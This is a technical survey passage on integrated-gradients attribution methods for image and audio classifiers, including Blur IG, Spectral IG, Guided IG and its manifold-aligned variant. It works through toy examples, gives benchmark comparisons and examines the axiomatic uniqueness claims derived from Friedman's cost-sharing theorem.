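The theorem is weaker still for images made of pixels. For one-dimensional signals made of separate samples, the unique kernel comes from Bessel functions instead of the Gaussian. Software often samples the Gaussian at whole pixels instead. Lindeberg shows that blurring the original signal this way never adds peaks, but going from one blurred version to a blurrier one can, unless the larger variance is an odd multiple of the smaller. Going from a variance of 1 to 3 is safe, but going from 1 to 2 may not be. The two kernels differ most at small scales, and Lindeberg (2023) found that the sampled Gaussian performs very poorly at very fine ones. For Blur IG, this mainly affects the end of the path, where the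 image is almost sharp.

Xu and colleagues use the curve x² + 1, which has a single minimum of 1, to compare the blur path with IG's paths from black and from noise. Blurring with variance t gives x² + 1 + t, so the minimum rises. Fading to black multiplies the curve by a fraction that shrinks to zero, so the minimum falls from 1 to 0. This fall breaks the axiom, though less seriously than the new minima that a noise baseline creates.

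The argument against a black baseline is rather technical here. The darkest point of a dip in brightness gets darker, but its surroundings darken faster, so the dip becomes harder to see. It is hard to say that this creates a feature. The practical objection to a black baseline is still that black pixels receive zero attribution.

### A black pixel on the blur path

A small example shows how blurring gets round that problem. Take nine pixels in a ring, so that there are no borders to worry about. One has the value 9 and the others are black, with the value 0. Applying the weights (¼, ½, ¼) once gives the bright pixel half of its old value and each neighbour a quarter. Repeated passes spread the light further, until every pixel has the value 1. Blur IG follows this sequence backwards:

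| Stage | Bright pixel | 1 pixel away | 2 away | 3 away | 4 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully blurred | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three passes | 2.81 | 2.11 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Two passes | 3.38 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| One pass | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On IG's path from a black image, the neighbour of the bright pixel stays at 0, so it receives zero attribution. On the blur path, its value rises from 1 to 2.25 and then falls to 0, and because it changes, the pixel can receive attribution.

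Suppose the model's score falls by 0.1 for every unit of brightness in this pixel, as it might for the class "black beetle". The rise from 1 to 2.25 contributes −0.125, and the fall from 2.25 to 0 contributes +0.225. The pixel's total attribution is +0.1, which is correctly positive because its darkness supports the prediction. If the score didn't depend on the pixel until the image was fairly sharp, the rise would contribute nothing and the attribution would be +0.225.

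Black pixels further from the bright one change mainly at the blurred end of the path. The pixel four places away is already at 0 when the image is three passes from sharp. The middle of a large dark object likewise changes only while the blur is wide enough to carry light in from outside. At those scales the network may not recognise anything yet, and its gradients may be small. Blur IG can therefore give the middle of the beetle a nonzero score, but it favours the edges.

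### Bridges, dogs and violins

To show what the scale adds, Xu and colleagues compared two classes, using an Inception-ResNet-v2 network trained on ImageNet. Most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" accumulated as the blur decreased from σ = 6 to σ = 3, while most of it for "Maltese dog" accumulated between σ = 3 and σ = 0. The dogs fill about as much of the picture as the bridges, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the arch is recognisable from its coarse shape, whereas telling a Maltese from other breeds takes fine detail.

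A single IG map can't separate the effects of coarse and fine detail, because IG brightens details of all sizes together. Blur IG shows when the network responds as an image is sharpened, but a network trained on sharp photographs may handle blurred ones badly. It could need fine detail only because it never learned to work without it.

In another example, the network correctly labelled a container as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and IG from a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the label as "water jug". This is better evidence that the network relied on the label than the map alone, because it comes from the network's behaviour on other pictures.

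They also applied the method to sound, with a network that recognises 635 kinds of audio event. The network's input is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. As they blurred a violin recording, its top label changed from violin to synthesizer and then to singing bowl, both of which sound smoother. With more blur, the label became a pure tone and finally silence.

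The network gave a violin recording the labels "Violin, fiddle" and "Music", but a different half of the pitch range supported each label. For "Violin, fiddle", the attributions in the upper half added up to a positive total about 19 times the size of the negative total in the lower half. For "Music", the upper half's total was negative and the lower half's was positive. Seven violin recordings together showed the same pattern.

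This finding about the network doesn't depend on Blur IG's scale. Pitch is a position in the spectrogram, so one could add up the scores for high and low notes separately with any method that scores individual pixels. Xu and colleagues don't report whether plain IG would give the same answer.

### Are the blurred images more natural?

Xu and colleagues argue that explanations improve when the intermediate images look natural to the network. To test this, they took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they recorded the last wrong label the network gave along the path before it settled on the right one. If the images on the path look natural, this label should be a plausible mistake.

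Xu and colleagues measured plausibility with WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The distance between two labels is the total number of steps from each up to their nearest common ancestor. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG from a noise baseline. They also describe a comparison with IG from a black baseline but give no figure for it. The missing figure is the more important one, because black is the more common baseline and, by their own analysis, less harmful than noise.

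The test of whether the distance was shorter by more than 0.25 on average passed narrowly, with a t-value of 1.674 against a minimum of 1.660. With the same figures, a margin of 0.26 would have failed, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.25. The evidence for some difference is stronger, because the reported numbers imply a t-value of about 2.9 for a margin of zero.

The WordNet measure doesn't account for visual similarity. For photographs of lemons, the most common last wrong label was "jackfruit" on the IG path and "ping-pong ball" on the blur path. WordNet places jackfruit closer to lemon because both are fruits, but a blurred lemon looks like a ping-pong ball. For the junco, a small bird, the most common last wrong label on the IG path was "stingray", which is not close to a junco in meaning or shape.

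The lemon example also shows the limits of the causality guarantee. Even if blurring creates no new peak in brightness, the network may classify the blurred image as something else. When the label changes from "ping-pong ball" to "lemon", part of the attribution may reflect details that rule out a ball, a comparison that the blur introduced.

### Whether Blur IG still has a baseline

Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, so the user doesn't have to choose between black, white and noise. Xu and colleagues write in the published conference version that their technique "subsumes the baseline" and doesn't need it as a parameter. But the most blurred image still serves as a baseline, because by completeness the attributions add up to the model's output for the photograph minus its output for that image, and the user still has to choose how blurred it is.

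Other sources also treat Blur IG as a choice of baseline. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* lists the Blur IG paper among earlier searches for a better baseline. Google Cloud's commercial explanation service has a setting, *BlurBaselineConfig*, that lets the user choose the σ of the blurred starting image. Google cites Blur IG as the motivation for this setting, but the service follows a straight line from the blurred image to the photograph instead of Blur IG's path.

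An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the starting point matters more than the path. They used DiffID, which is an insertion-test score minus a deletion-test score, so higher is better. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet18 network, plain IG scored 0.156 from a black image, 0.272 from an image of average colour and 0.304 from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blur IG scored 0.312 in their main comparison. If the two runs are comparable, the blurred baseline alone accounts for over nine-tenths of Blur IG's advantage over IG from black. The experiment covers only one network and one measure, but it casts doubt on how much the path itself contributes.

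A blurred baseline also determines which kinds of evidence the map can show, because blurring removes detail but keeps the broad distribution of colour. If a network recognised a class entirely by its average colour, the score would hardly change along the path, leaving almost nothing to attribute. A perfectly uniform image would get zero attribution everywhere, whatever score the network gave it.

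Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Blur IG is biased towards shape and IG towards colour. In their example, a photograph of a baboon, IG with a greyscale copy as the baseline highlights the animal's pink face and bottom, since the two images differ only in colour. With a black baseline, IG emphasises the light parts. Blur IG traces the overall shape, especially the head and limbs. Blur IG alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a network relies on colour. On everyday photographs, Blur IG also located objects less accurately than XRAI and Grad-CAM, though it did better on retinal scans.

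### Spectral IG: detail in order of singular values

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2026, also builds the image from coarse to fine, but without blurring. It starts from a black image and subtracts it from the photograph. Singular value decomposition then splits each colour channel of the difference into patterns, each a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one. A pattern's singular value measures its strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns usually carry the large shapes and the weakest carry fine texture and noise.

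With p for progress along the path from 0 to 1, the image at each point is

γ(p) = x′ + Σₖ gₖ(p) dₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Here x′ is the baseline, uₖ and vₖ are the two profiles of pattern k, and dₖ is its singular value. The factor gₖ rises from 0 to 1 as the pattern fades in. It starts to rise at p = (1 − ω)(1 − dₖ/d₁), where d₁ is the largest singular value, and reaches 1 once p has increased by ω. At the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern fades in between p = 0 and 0.4, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns fade in together and the method becomes plain IG.

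Black pixels can receive attribution on this path too. Suppose a 2 × 2 image has the values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Its strongest pattern alone gives about 1.17 and 0.72 in the top row and 0.72 and 0.45 in the bottom row. If the patterns are added one after the other, the black pixel rises to about 0.45 and then returns to 0, much like the neighbour in the ring of nine.

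Kim and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on three image collections and three networks. The table gives the DiffID scores for Blur IG and Spectral IG, with the higher score in bold.

| Images | Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | Blur IG | **0.546** | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| | Spectral IG | 0.521 | **0.653** | **0.533** |
| Flowers | Blur IG | **0.263** | 0.312 | 0.256 |
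| | Spectral IG | 0.253 | **0.322** | **0.282** |
| ImageNet | Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| | Spectral IG | **0.342** | **0.374** | **0.378** |

Spectral IG scores higher than Blur IG in seven of the nine cases, and its lead is clearest on ImageNet. Its advantage comes from the insertion test, while Blur IG did better on the deletion test in six of the nine cases. Removing the pixels that Blur IG ranks highest evidently damages a prediction quickly, which fits its emphasis on edges. But Kim and colleagues criticise that emphasis, arguing that Blur IG's maps tend to trace an object's silhouette.

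They also ran tests that depend less on the network's reaction to damaged images. In one, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from a set of small photographs and retrained the network on what was left. With half the pixels gone, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent for Spectral IG, lower than for any other method. In another, they checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object. Averaged over the three networks, it did in 66.9 per cent of cases for Spectral IG and 64.8 per cent for Blur IG.

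The order from coarse to fine doesn't explain these results by itself. When Kim and colleagues replaced the singular values with three older ways of separating coarse structure from fine, average DiffID over the nine cases fell from 0.405 to between 0.273 and 0.351. Blur IG averages 0.390 over the same cases, better than all three. The score also depends on ω. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the score for pet breeds on ResNet18 from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below plain IG's 0.379.

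The mathematical argument for Spectral IG is that, for any fixed number of patterns, the strongest ones approximate the full difference most closely, measured by squared error. Kim and colleagues caution that this justifies the order in which the path adds patterns but doesn't prove that the attributions are faithful to the model. Strong patterns also may not be the meaningful ones. In the team's tests on text classifiers, adding patterns strictly in order of singular value lowered the scores in three of four cases. The method came close to plain IG's results only when most patterns faded in together.

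## Guided integrated gradients: a path chosen by the model's gradients

Guided IG uses the classifier's gradients to set the order in which pixels change from their baseline values to their values in the photograph. Pixels with small gradients change before those with large ones. The paths of IG and Blur IG depend only on the image and the starting point, so they are the same for every classifier. Guided IG's path between the same two images can differ from one classifier to another.

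Kapishnikov and colleagues, who introduced Guided IG in 2021, call it an adaptive path method. It uses the same integral as any other path method, but the path γ may also depend on the model F. Completeness still holds, because it holds for every path between the two images. Guided IG is meant to remove the scattered high scores that IG gives to pixels away from the object, like those around the house finch.

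### How stray gradients build up

When IG takes a small step along its straight line, the model's output changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

This sum can be close to zero even when its terms are large. If two pixels each rise by 0.1 and their gradients are 10 and −10, the output doesn't change, but IG gives the first pixel +1 and the second −1.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the model's output with its gradients along the path from a black image to a photograph. The output hardly changed over the last 70 per cent of the path, but the gradients stayed large. They report that the full gradient is an order of magnitude larger than its component along the path, so most of it points in directions other than the path's.

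If these stray gradients changed at random from step to step, their contributions would cancel out and do little harm. To test whether they did, Kapishnikov and colleagues took the gradients at 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the path for the house finch and compared the direction of each with the gradients at all the other steps. The gradients tended to correlate, so the same pixels kept gaining or losing score. In the two-pixel example, five identical steps would leave the pixels with +5 and −5. These scores still sum to zero, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem.

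Kapishnikov and colleagues explain that an image on the straight line can have close neighbours with very high and very low scores for the class. The slopes between these neighbours are steep even if the score stays level along the line. In an abstract on Google's research site, they call the neighbours adversarial examples, a term for images that a tiny change has pushed into a different classification.

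However, large scores of opposite sign are not always noise. In the linear model F = 10x − 10y, moving both variables from 0 to 1 leaves the output unchanged because x raises it by 10 and y lowers it by 10. Every path gives these scores because the gradients are constant. A different path can only help where the gradients vary, and it can't show whether a pixel outside the bird is irrelevant or is evidence that the network uses.

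### The ideal path and the greedy one

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path that minimises

ℓ_noise = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ(α) × ∂γᵢ(α)/∂α| dα

This is the path integral with absolute values inside it, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel. A path that repeatedly raises and lowers a pixel's score therefore gets a high total. The total is always at least |F(x) − F(x′)|, the size of the overall change in the output. A path reaches that minimum if no pixel's contribution ever has the opposite sign to the overall change, and many paths may do so.

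Finding the best path would require knowing the model's output at every possible image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Even if each could only be at its starting or final value, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 images to examine. Guided IG therefore uses a greedy rule, which makes the cheapest move available at each step without looking ahead:

1. Start at the baseline. Add up the distances that all the pixels have to travel, and divide the total into equal steps (200 in the published experiments).
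2. Compute the model's gradient at the current image.
3. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move these pixels towards their final values until they have covered the distance for this step. If they all arrive early, select the next 10 per cent using the same gradients.
5. For each pixel that moved, multiply its gradient by its change in value and add the result to its attribution.
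6. Return to step 2, and stop when the image matches the photograph.

In a small example, four pixels start at 0 and must reach 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, a total distance of 2.0. With four steps, each step covers 0.5. For simplicity, the algorithm selects one pixel at a time, and the gradients at the baseline are 3, −0.1, 1 and 0.5. The second pixel moves first because it has the smallest absolute gradient. It reaches 0.4 and receives an attribution of 0.4 × −0.1 = −0.04. The gradient's sign affects the attribution but not the order in which pixels move. The remaining 0.1 of the step goes to the fourth pixel, which has the next smallest absolute gradient and receives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The algorithm then computes new gradients.

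The greedy rule does not guarantee a lower ℓ_noise than the straight line, because a step with small gradients now can lead to one with large gradients later. The rule also leaves the black beetle problem unsolved, because a black pixel's value never changes on a path from a black baseline. As with XRAI, the user can average the results from a black and a white baseline.

### Length and running time

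At each step of the Guided IG path, a pixel either keeps its value or moves towards its final value. The path's L1 length, the sum of all absolute changes in pixel values, is therefore the same as the straight line's. Its L2 length, the ordinary geometric length, is usually greater. For example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has an L2 length of about 1.41, while a path that changes one variable and then the other has an L2 length of 2.

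For N pixel values, the path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line, or about 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. It reaches that limit only if the values change one at a time and all change by the same total amount. If a tenth of them change by equal amounts at each step, the path is about √10, or 3.2, times as long. A longer path needs more sample points for the same accuracy.

Guided IG and IG compute a similar number of gradients, but IG can process its intermediate images in parallel because they are all known in advance. Guided IG must compute the gradient at one image before it can construct the next. A user with many photographs can still process them in parallel, one step at a time.

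### The x²y example with an adaptive path

The function F(x, y) = x²y shows how much the order in which the inputs change can affect their attributions. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives x two-thirds of the credit and y one-third. The gradients are 2xy for x and x² for y. In the continuous limit, Guided IG takes infinitely small steps.

Both gradients are zero at the start, so the rule selects both variables and they begin to move together. As soon as they have equal positive values, the gradient for y is half that for x, so y moves alone. Its gradient remains the smaller one until y reaches 1. During this move, y receives almost no attribution because x is still close to 0, which keeps the product near 0. Then x rises to 1 and receives the whole change in the output, which gives an attribution of (1, 0).

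Neither gradient is ever negative here, so every path on which x and y only increase has the same ℓ_noise of 1, including the straight line. The extreme split therefore comes from the greedy rule, not the ideal objective. It is also sensitive to the baseline. From the baseline (0.01, 0), the gradient for x is 0 and the gradient for y is 0.0001, so x moves first. It continues to have the smaller gradient until it reaches 1, and then y receives all the credit. Changing the baseline by 0.01 thus changes the attributions from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while IG's attribution for x only changes from 0.667 to 0.663.

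The same thing could happen in a photograph. If a network recognises a bird only when both the eye and the beak are visible, whichever appears last gets most of the attribution. Guided IG changes the pixels with the largest gradients last, which probably helps explain why its maps are so concentrated.

### Anchors

To keep the path near the straight line, Kapishnikov and colleagues also add a distance penalty to the objective, which becomes ℓ_noise + λℓ_distance. The term ℓ_distance adds up how far the path is from the straight line, and λ sets its weight. A very large λ gives IG, and λ = 0 gives the original objective.

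In practice, Guided IG approximates the penalty with anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. K anchors divide the line into K + 1 segments. Guided IG runs on each segment in turn and adds up the attributions. GIG(20) has twenty anchors, and GIG(0) is the unbounded version with none.

For x²y, one anchor at (0.5, 0.5) produces two shorter trips. On the first, y moves for free and x then receives 0.125. On the second, y is again the cheaper variable, but x is now 0.5, so y receives 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125. Then x rises from 0.5 to 1 and receives 0.75. The total is 0.875 for x and 0.125 for y. More anchors bring the result closer to IG:

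| Path | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG, no anchors | 1 | 0 |
| Guided IG, 1 anchor | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Guided IG, 3 anchors | 0.781 | 0.219 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| IG | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With twenty anchors, no pixel can be ahead of another by more than 1/21, or about 5 per cent, of the change from its baseline value to its input value. If the baseline is black, every intermediate image therefore looks much like a darkened version of the photograph. Without anchors, one pixel can reach full brightness while its neighbour is still black.

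Anchors shorten the path and keep it away from very unusual images, but they force it through fixed points on the line it was meant to avoid. If an anchor lies where gradients are steep, the path can't avoid that region. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest twenty anchors as a reasonable default. Without anchors, the method located objects slightly better on everyday photographs, but it needed them to work well on retinal scans.

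### Testing the method on closed loops

The correct attributions for a photograph are unknown, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found a case where they could argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero. They built paths that start at a photograph A, pass through two random points B and C, and return to A. The model's output is the same at the start and the end, so completeness makes the attributions sum to zero. For individual pixels, they define the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. Every loop can also run in reverse, which gives each pixel the opposite score, so the average is zero.

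They applied IG and Guided IG to each leg of the loop, added up each pixel's results, and measured how far the totals were from zero. They used 10,000 random loops, 50 for each of 200 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Mean squared error, Guided IG | Mean squared error, IG | IG's error relative to Guided IG's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 times |
| Inception | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 times |
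| ResNet | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 times |

Guided IG has the lower error on all three networks, but halving every score would also cut the squared error to a quarter. Scores about half as large as IG's could therefore produce these results without being more accurate. Completeness doesn't rule this out, since scores of 5 and −4 have the same sum as scores of 1 and 0. Dividing each error by the typical size of the scores on the three legs would show whether Guided IG is more accurate or only gives smaller scores, but the paper gives only the raw errors.

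A later experiment suggests that size may play a part. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, added small random changes to 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest change in each map. In absolute terms, Guided IG's maps changed less than IG's on all six networks tested. Relative to the size of each map, they changed more on four of the six. On ResNet101, for example, Guided IG's absolute change was 0.37 against 0.69 for IG, but its relative change was 88 against 30. The relative figures vary widely, and on one network IG's was about six times that of Guided IG. Comparing only absolute changes can therefore mislead, though these results don't show that Guided IG is less stable overall.

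The result of a closed-loop test also depends on the loops. The function x²y makes this easy to check:

| Loop | IG's totals for x and y | Guided IG's totals for x and y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0) | −2/3, +2/3 | −1/3, +1/3 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0) | 0, 0 | +2/3, −2/3 |

On the triangular loop, Guided IG's squared error is a quarter of IG's, much as in the published test. On the trip out and back, IG makes no error because it returns along the same line, so every contribution cancels. Guided IG returns by a different route. From (1, 1), y falls to 0.5, where the two gradients become equal, and then both variables fall together along y = x/2. The return trip therefore attributes −1/3 to x and −2/3 to y, which doesn't cancel the (1, 0) from the outward trip.

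Defining the correct answer as an average over paths doesn't clearly favour Guided IG either. Kapishnikov and colleagues compare their definition to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. For x²y there are two orders, and averaging over them gives each variable ½. IG's split of ⅔ and ⅓ is closer to this than Guided IG's split of 1 and 0.

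### Do the intermediate images make sense to the network?

Halfway along an unbounded Guided IG path, some pixels have their final colours and others are still black. A network trained on photographs has not been trained on images like this, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it handles real images. This is one of the reasons Kapishnikov and colleagues use anchors.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, reply that anchors bring back the straight line that Guided IG was meant to avoid. Their argument relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to change together, so realistic changes to an image follow this surface. Guided IG changes pixels separately,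 so it can leave the surface. For example, if images were natural only when two neighbouring pixels were equally bright, changing one pixel without the other would immediately produce an unnatural image.

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for small steps. A step leaves the surface if the part of it pointing away from the surface is large enough compared with the surface's curvature. They argue that Guided IG's steps will almost always meet this condition, and that the deviations build up along the path. They assume in the proof that the step starts on the surface, which is doubtful for a path that begins with a black image. In the two-pixel example, IG's straight line would stay on the surface, so this is an argument against the order in which Guided IG changes pixels, not against path methods in general.

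There is some evidence that closeness to the surface affects how maps look. In a user study reported in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), researchers split attributions for handwritten digits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Participants judged the first part more structured. That makes such maps easier to read, but it doesn't establish that they describe the network better.

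### Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

Kim and colleagues propose applying the greedy rule to a compressed version of the image. Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on many images. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Changing one number in the code usually changes many pixels together, in a pattern the decoder learned from real images.

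The method encodes both the baseline and the photograph, and starts from the baseline's code. At each step, it decodes the current code into an image and computes how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier's output. It then moves the 5 per cent of numbers with the smallest effects towards their values in the photograph's code. This produces a series of decoded images x̃⁰, x̃¹, …, x̃ᴷ, with the real baseline and the real photograph substituted at the two ends. The attribution of pixel i is

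Aᵢ = Σₖ ∂F(x̃ᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (x̃ᵏ⁺¹ᵢ − x̃ᵏᵢ), with the sum over k from 0 to K − 1

The scores therefore still belong to pixels, although the path runs through latent codes. As with Blur IG, a black pixel can receive attribution. The last step jumps from a decoded image to the real photograph, so any decoding error ends up in the map. The printed algorithm can also select numbers that have already reached their final values. Any numbers that have not reached their final values by the last step then jump to them.

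Kim and colleagues' main measure is DiffID, as it was in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Higher scores are better:

| Images | Network | IG | Guided IG | Manifold-Aligned Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | **0.464** |
| | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.556 | **0.591** |
| | InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.359 | **0.431** |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | **0.239** |
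| | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.254 | **0.346** |
| | InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.255 | **0.313** |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.254 | **0.271** |
| | VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.284 | **0.326** |
| | InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.277 | **0.328** |

The new method beats Guided IG in all nine cases, but sometimes only narrowly. In a larger test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, it scored 0.267 and Guided IG scored 0.253, though Guided IG was slightly better on the deletion part. The results in the table use an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. With the one from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1, the new method's score for ImageNet and ResNet18 fell to 0.236, below Guided IG's, even though that autoencoder reproduced images most accurately of the four Kim and colleagues tried.

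The comparison in the Manifold-Aligned Guided IG paper doesn't include Blur IG, but Blur IG's scores on ResNet18 and VGG16 in the Spectral IG paper are higher than those of Manifold-Aligned Guided IG in four of six cases. The two papers' results don't match perfectly. For example, Guided IG on pet breeds with VGG16 scores 0.556 in one paper and 0.471 in the other. Even so, a simple blur seems to do about as well as a path that needs a separately trained generative model.

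Kim and colleagues also tested whether their path stays closer to natural images. They measured how different each intermediate image looked from the photograph, and the average difference on ImageNet was 28.5 per cent lower than for Guided IG. This measures closeness to one photograph rather than to natural images in general. In a more direct test, they compared the features that the classifier extracts from the intermediate images with those it extracts from real ones. About 57 per cent of the new method's images fell within the range of real images, compared with 40 per cent for Guided IG.

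Guided IG does less well when judged by the classifier's confidence. Averaged over the path, ResNet18 gave the correct class a probability of 2.7 per cent with Guided IG and 5.1 per cent with the new method. For InceptionV1, the figures were 2.9 and 3.1 per cent. On both paths, the networks evidently do not recognise the object until near the end, so most of the attribution must go to whatever changes last.

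Kim and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned by randomising ResNet18's weights and scoring how consistently the maps changed. The new method scored 0.63, clearly better than Guided IG at 0.31 and IG at 0.07. An adaptive path has a natural advantage on this test because the weights determine both the gradients and the path.

The new method is also slower, taking 5.1 seconds per image on fast graphics processors, compared with about 1 second for IG and 2.2 seconds for Guided IG. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes an earlier method that follows the shortest curved path through an autoencoder's latent space, without using the classifier. It took 47 seconds in the same test. It also scored lower than Guided IG on pet breeds, so staying near natural images is not enough on its own to outperform Guided IG. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method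 still scores lower than Grad-CAM on the ImageNet insertion test and may work poorly on images unlike those used to train the autoencoder.

### Other ways to choose the path

Guided IG chooses its path one step at a time, while some later methods optimize the path as a whole. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) measure a path's length by how much the model's output changes along it, and look for the shortest path. They call the method Geodesic Integrated Gradients and also abbreviate it to GIG, which is easy to confuse with Guided IG. For photographs, they start with the straight line and adjust it to avoid steep gradients while staying fairly close to it, much like Guided IG's objective with the distance penalty. Pixel values may move away from both their starting and final values. In a picture of black jets, the resulting map marks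 the aircraft, which IG largely misses.

Salek and Enguehard also present a theorem that such a path prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. The linear model F = 10x − 10y is a counterexample. Its output is the same at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but every path between them gives x a score of +10 and y a score of −10. The support for the method therefore comes from its test results.

Another method, IG², does the opposite of Guided IG and seeks out steep gradients, to avoid regions where the output has levelled off. In Kim and colleagues' tests with three networks, it beat Guided IG with all three on pet breeds and with one on ImageNet, but lost with the other two on ImageNet and with all three on flowers. Since IG² also starts from a different reference image, these results don't isolate the effect of the path. *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026) describes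 a method that uses no baseline. It tries random changes to the photograph and looks for the features that, when altered, make the network's confidence in the class collapse.

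## Which mathematical guarantees each method keeps

The case for integrated gradients rests partly on a two-step uniqueness argument. Only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms, and among path methods only the one that follows a straight line also preserves symmetry. Xu and colleagues reused the first step to justify Blur IG, then used scale-space theory to choose their path. The integrated gradients and Blur IG papers both took the first step from a theorem that Eric Friedman published in a game-theory journal in 2004, and neither proved that the theorem applies to neural networks.

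### Friedman's cost-sharing theorem

Friedman studied how to split a shared cost. Each participant demands some amount of a service, F gives the total cost of meeting all the demands, and a rule assigns each participant a share. He proved that a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods with monotone paths, meaning paths on which each demand moves only towards its final value.

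*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists the assumptions behind this result: serving nobody costs nothing, extra demand never lowers the cost, the cost function has no kinks, and nobody's share is negative. The last three don't hold for classifiers. Brightening a pixel can lower the score, common network layers put kinks in the function, and attributions have to be negative when pixels count against the class.

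Their counterexample uses F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Every monotone path between these points keeps x₂ at 0, so both variables receive zero. Lundstrom and colleagues instead take a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Leg of the path | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | 0 | 0, since x₁ = 0 |
| (0, 1) → (1, 1) | +1, since x₂ = 1 | 0 |
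| (1, 1) → (1, 0) | 0 | −1, since x₁ = 1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

This method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but no average of monotone paths can produce (1, −1). The uniqueness claim is therefore false if "path methods" has the same meaning as in Friedman's theorem.

Xu and colleagues also require affine scale invariance, which means that attributions don't depend on a feature's units or zero point. For example, switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change the attributions once the model has been adjusted to match. The claim still fails with this extra axiom, because Lundstrom and colleagues satisfy it with a path that goes once round the unit square before taking the diagonal. For F = x₁x₂², that path gives attributions of (−2/3, 5/3), so x₁ gets a negative attribution even though increasing it never lowers F.

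The claim might be true if it were widened to include paths with detours, but Friedman's theorem does not cover such paths, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave the question open. Even the wider claim would need a limit on path length, because an average over longer and longer detours may not converge.

### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the original claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if the model's output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature may receive a negative attribution. For models without kinks, the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and non-decreasing positivity are weighted averages of monotone path methods.

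The proof turns a classifier into something like a cost function. A smooth F has bounded slopes over a bounded range of pixel values, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and the linear function can then be subtracted because of linearity.

The result extends to networks with kinks as long as the paths don't run along them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example of a path that does: the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for the function max(x₁, x₂). The two variables are equal everywhere on this line, so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it and IG is undefined.

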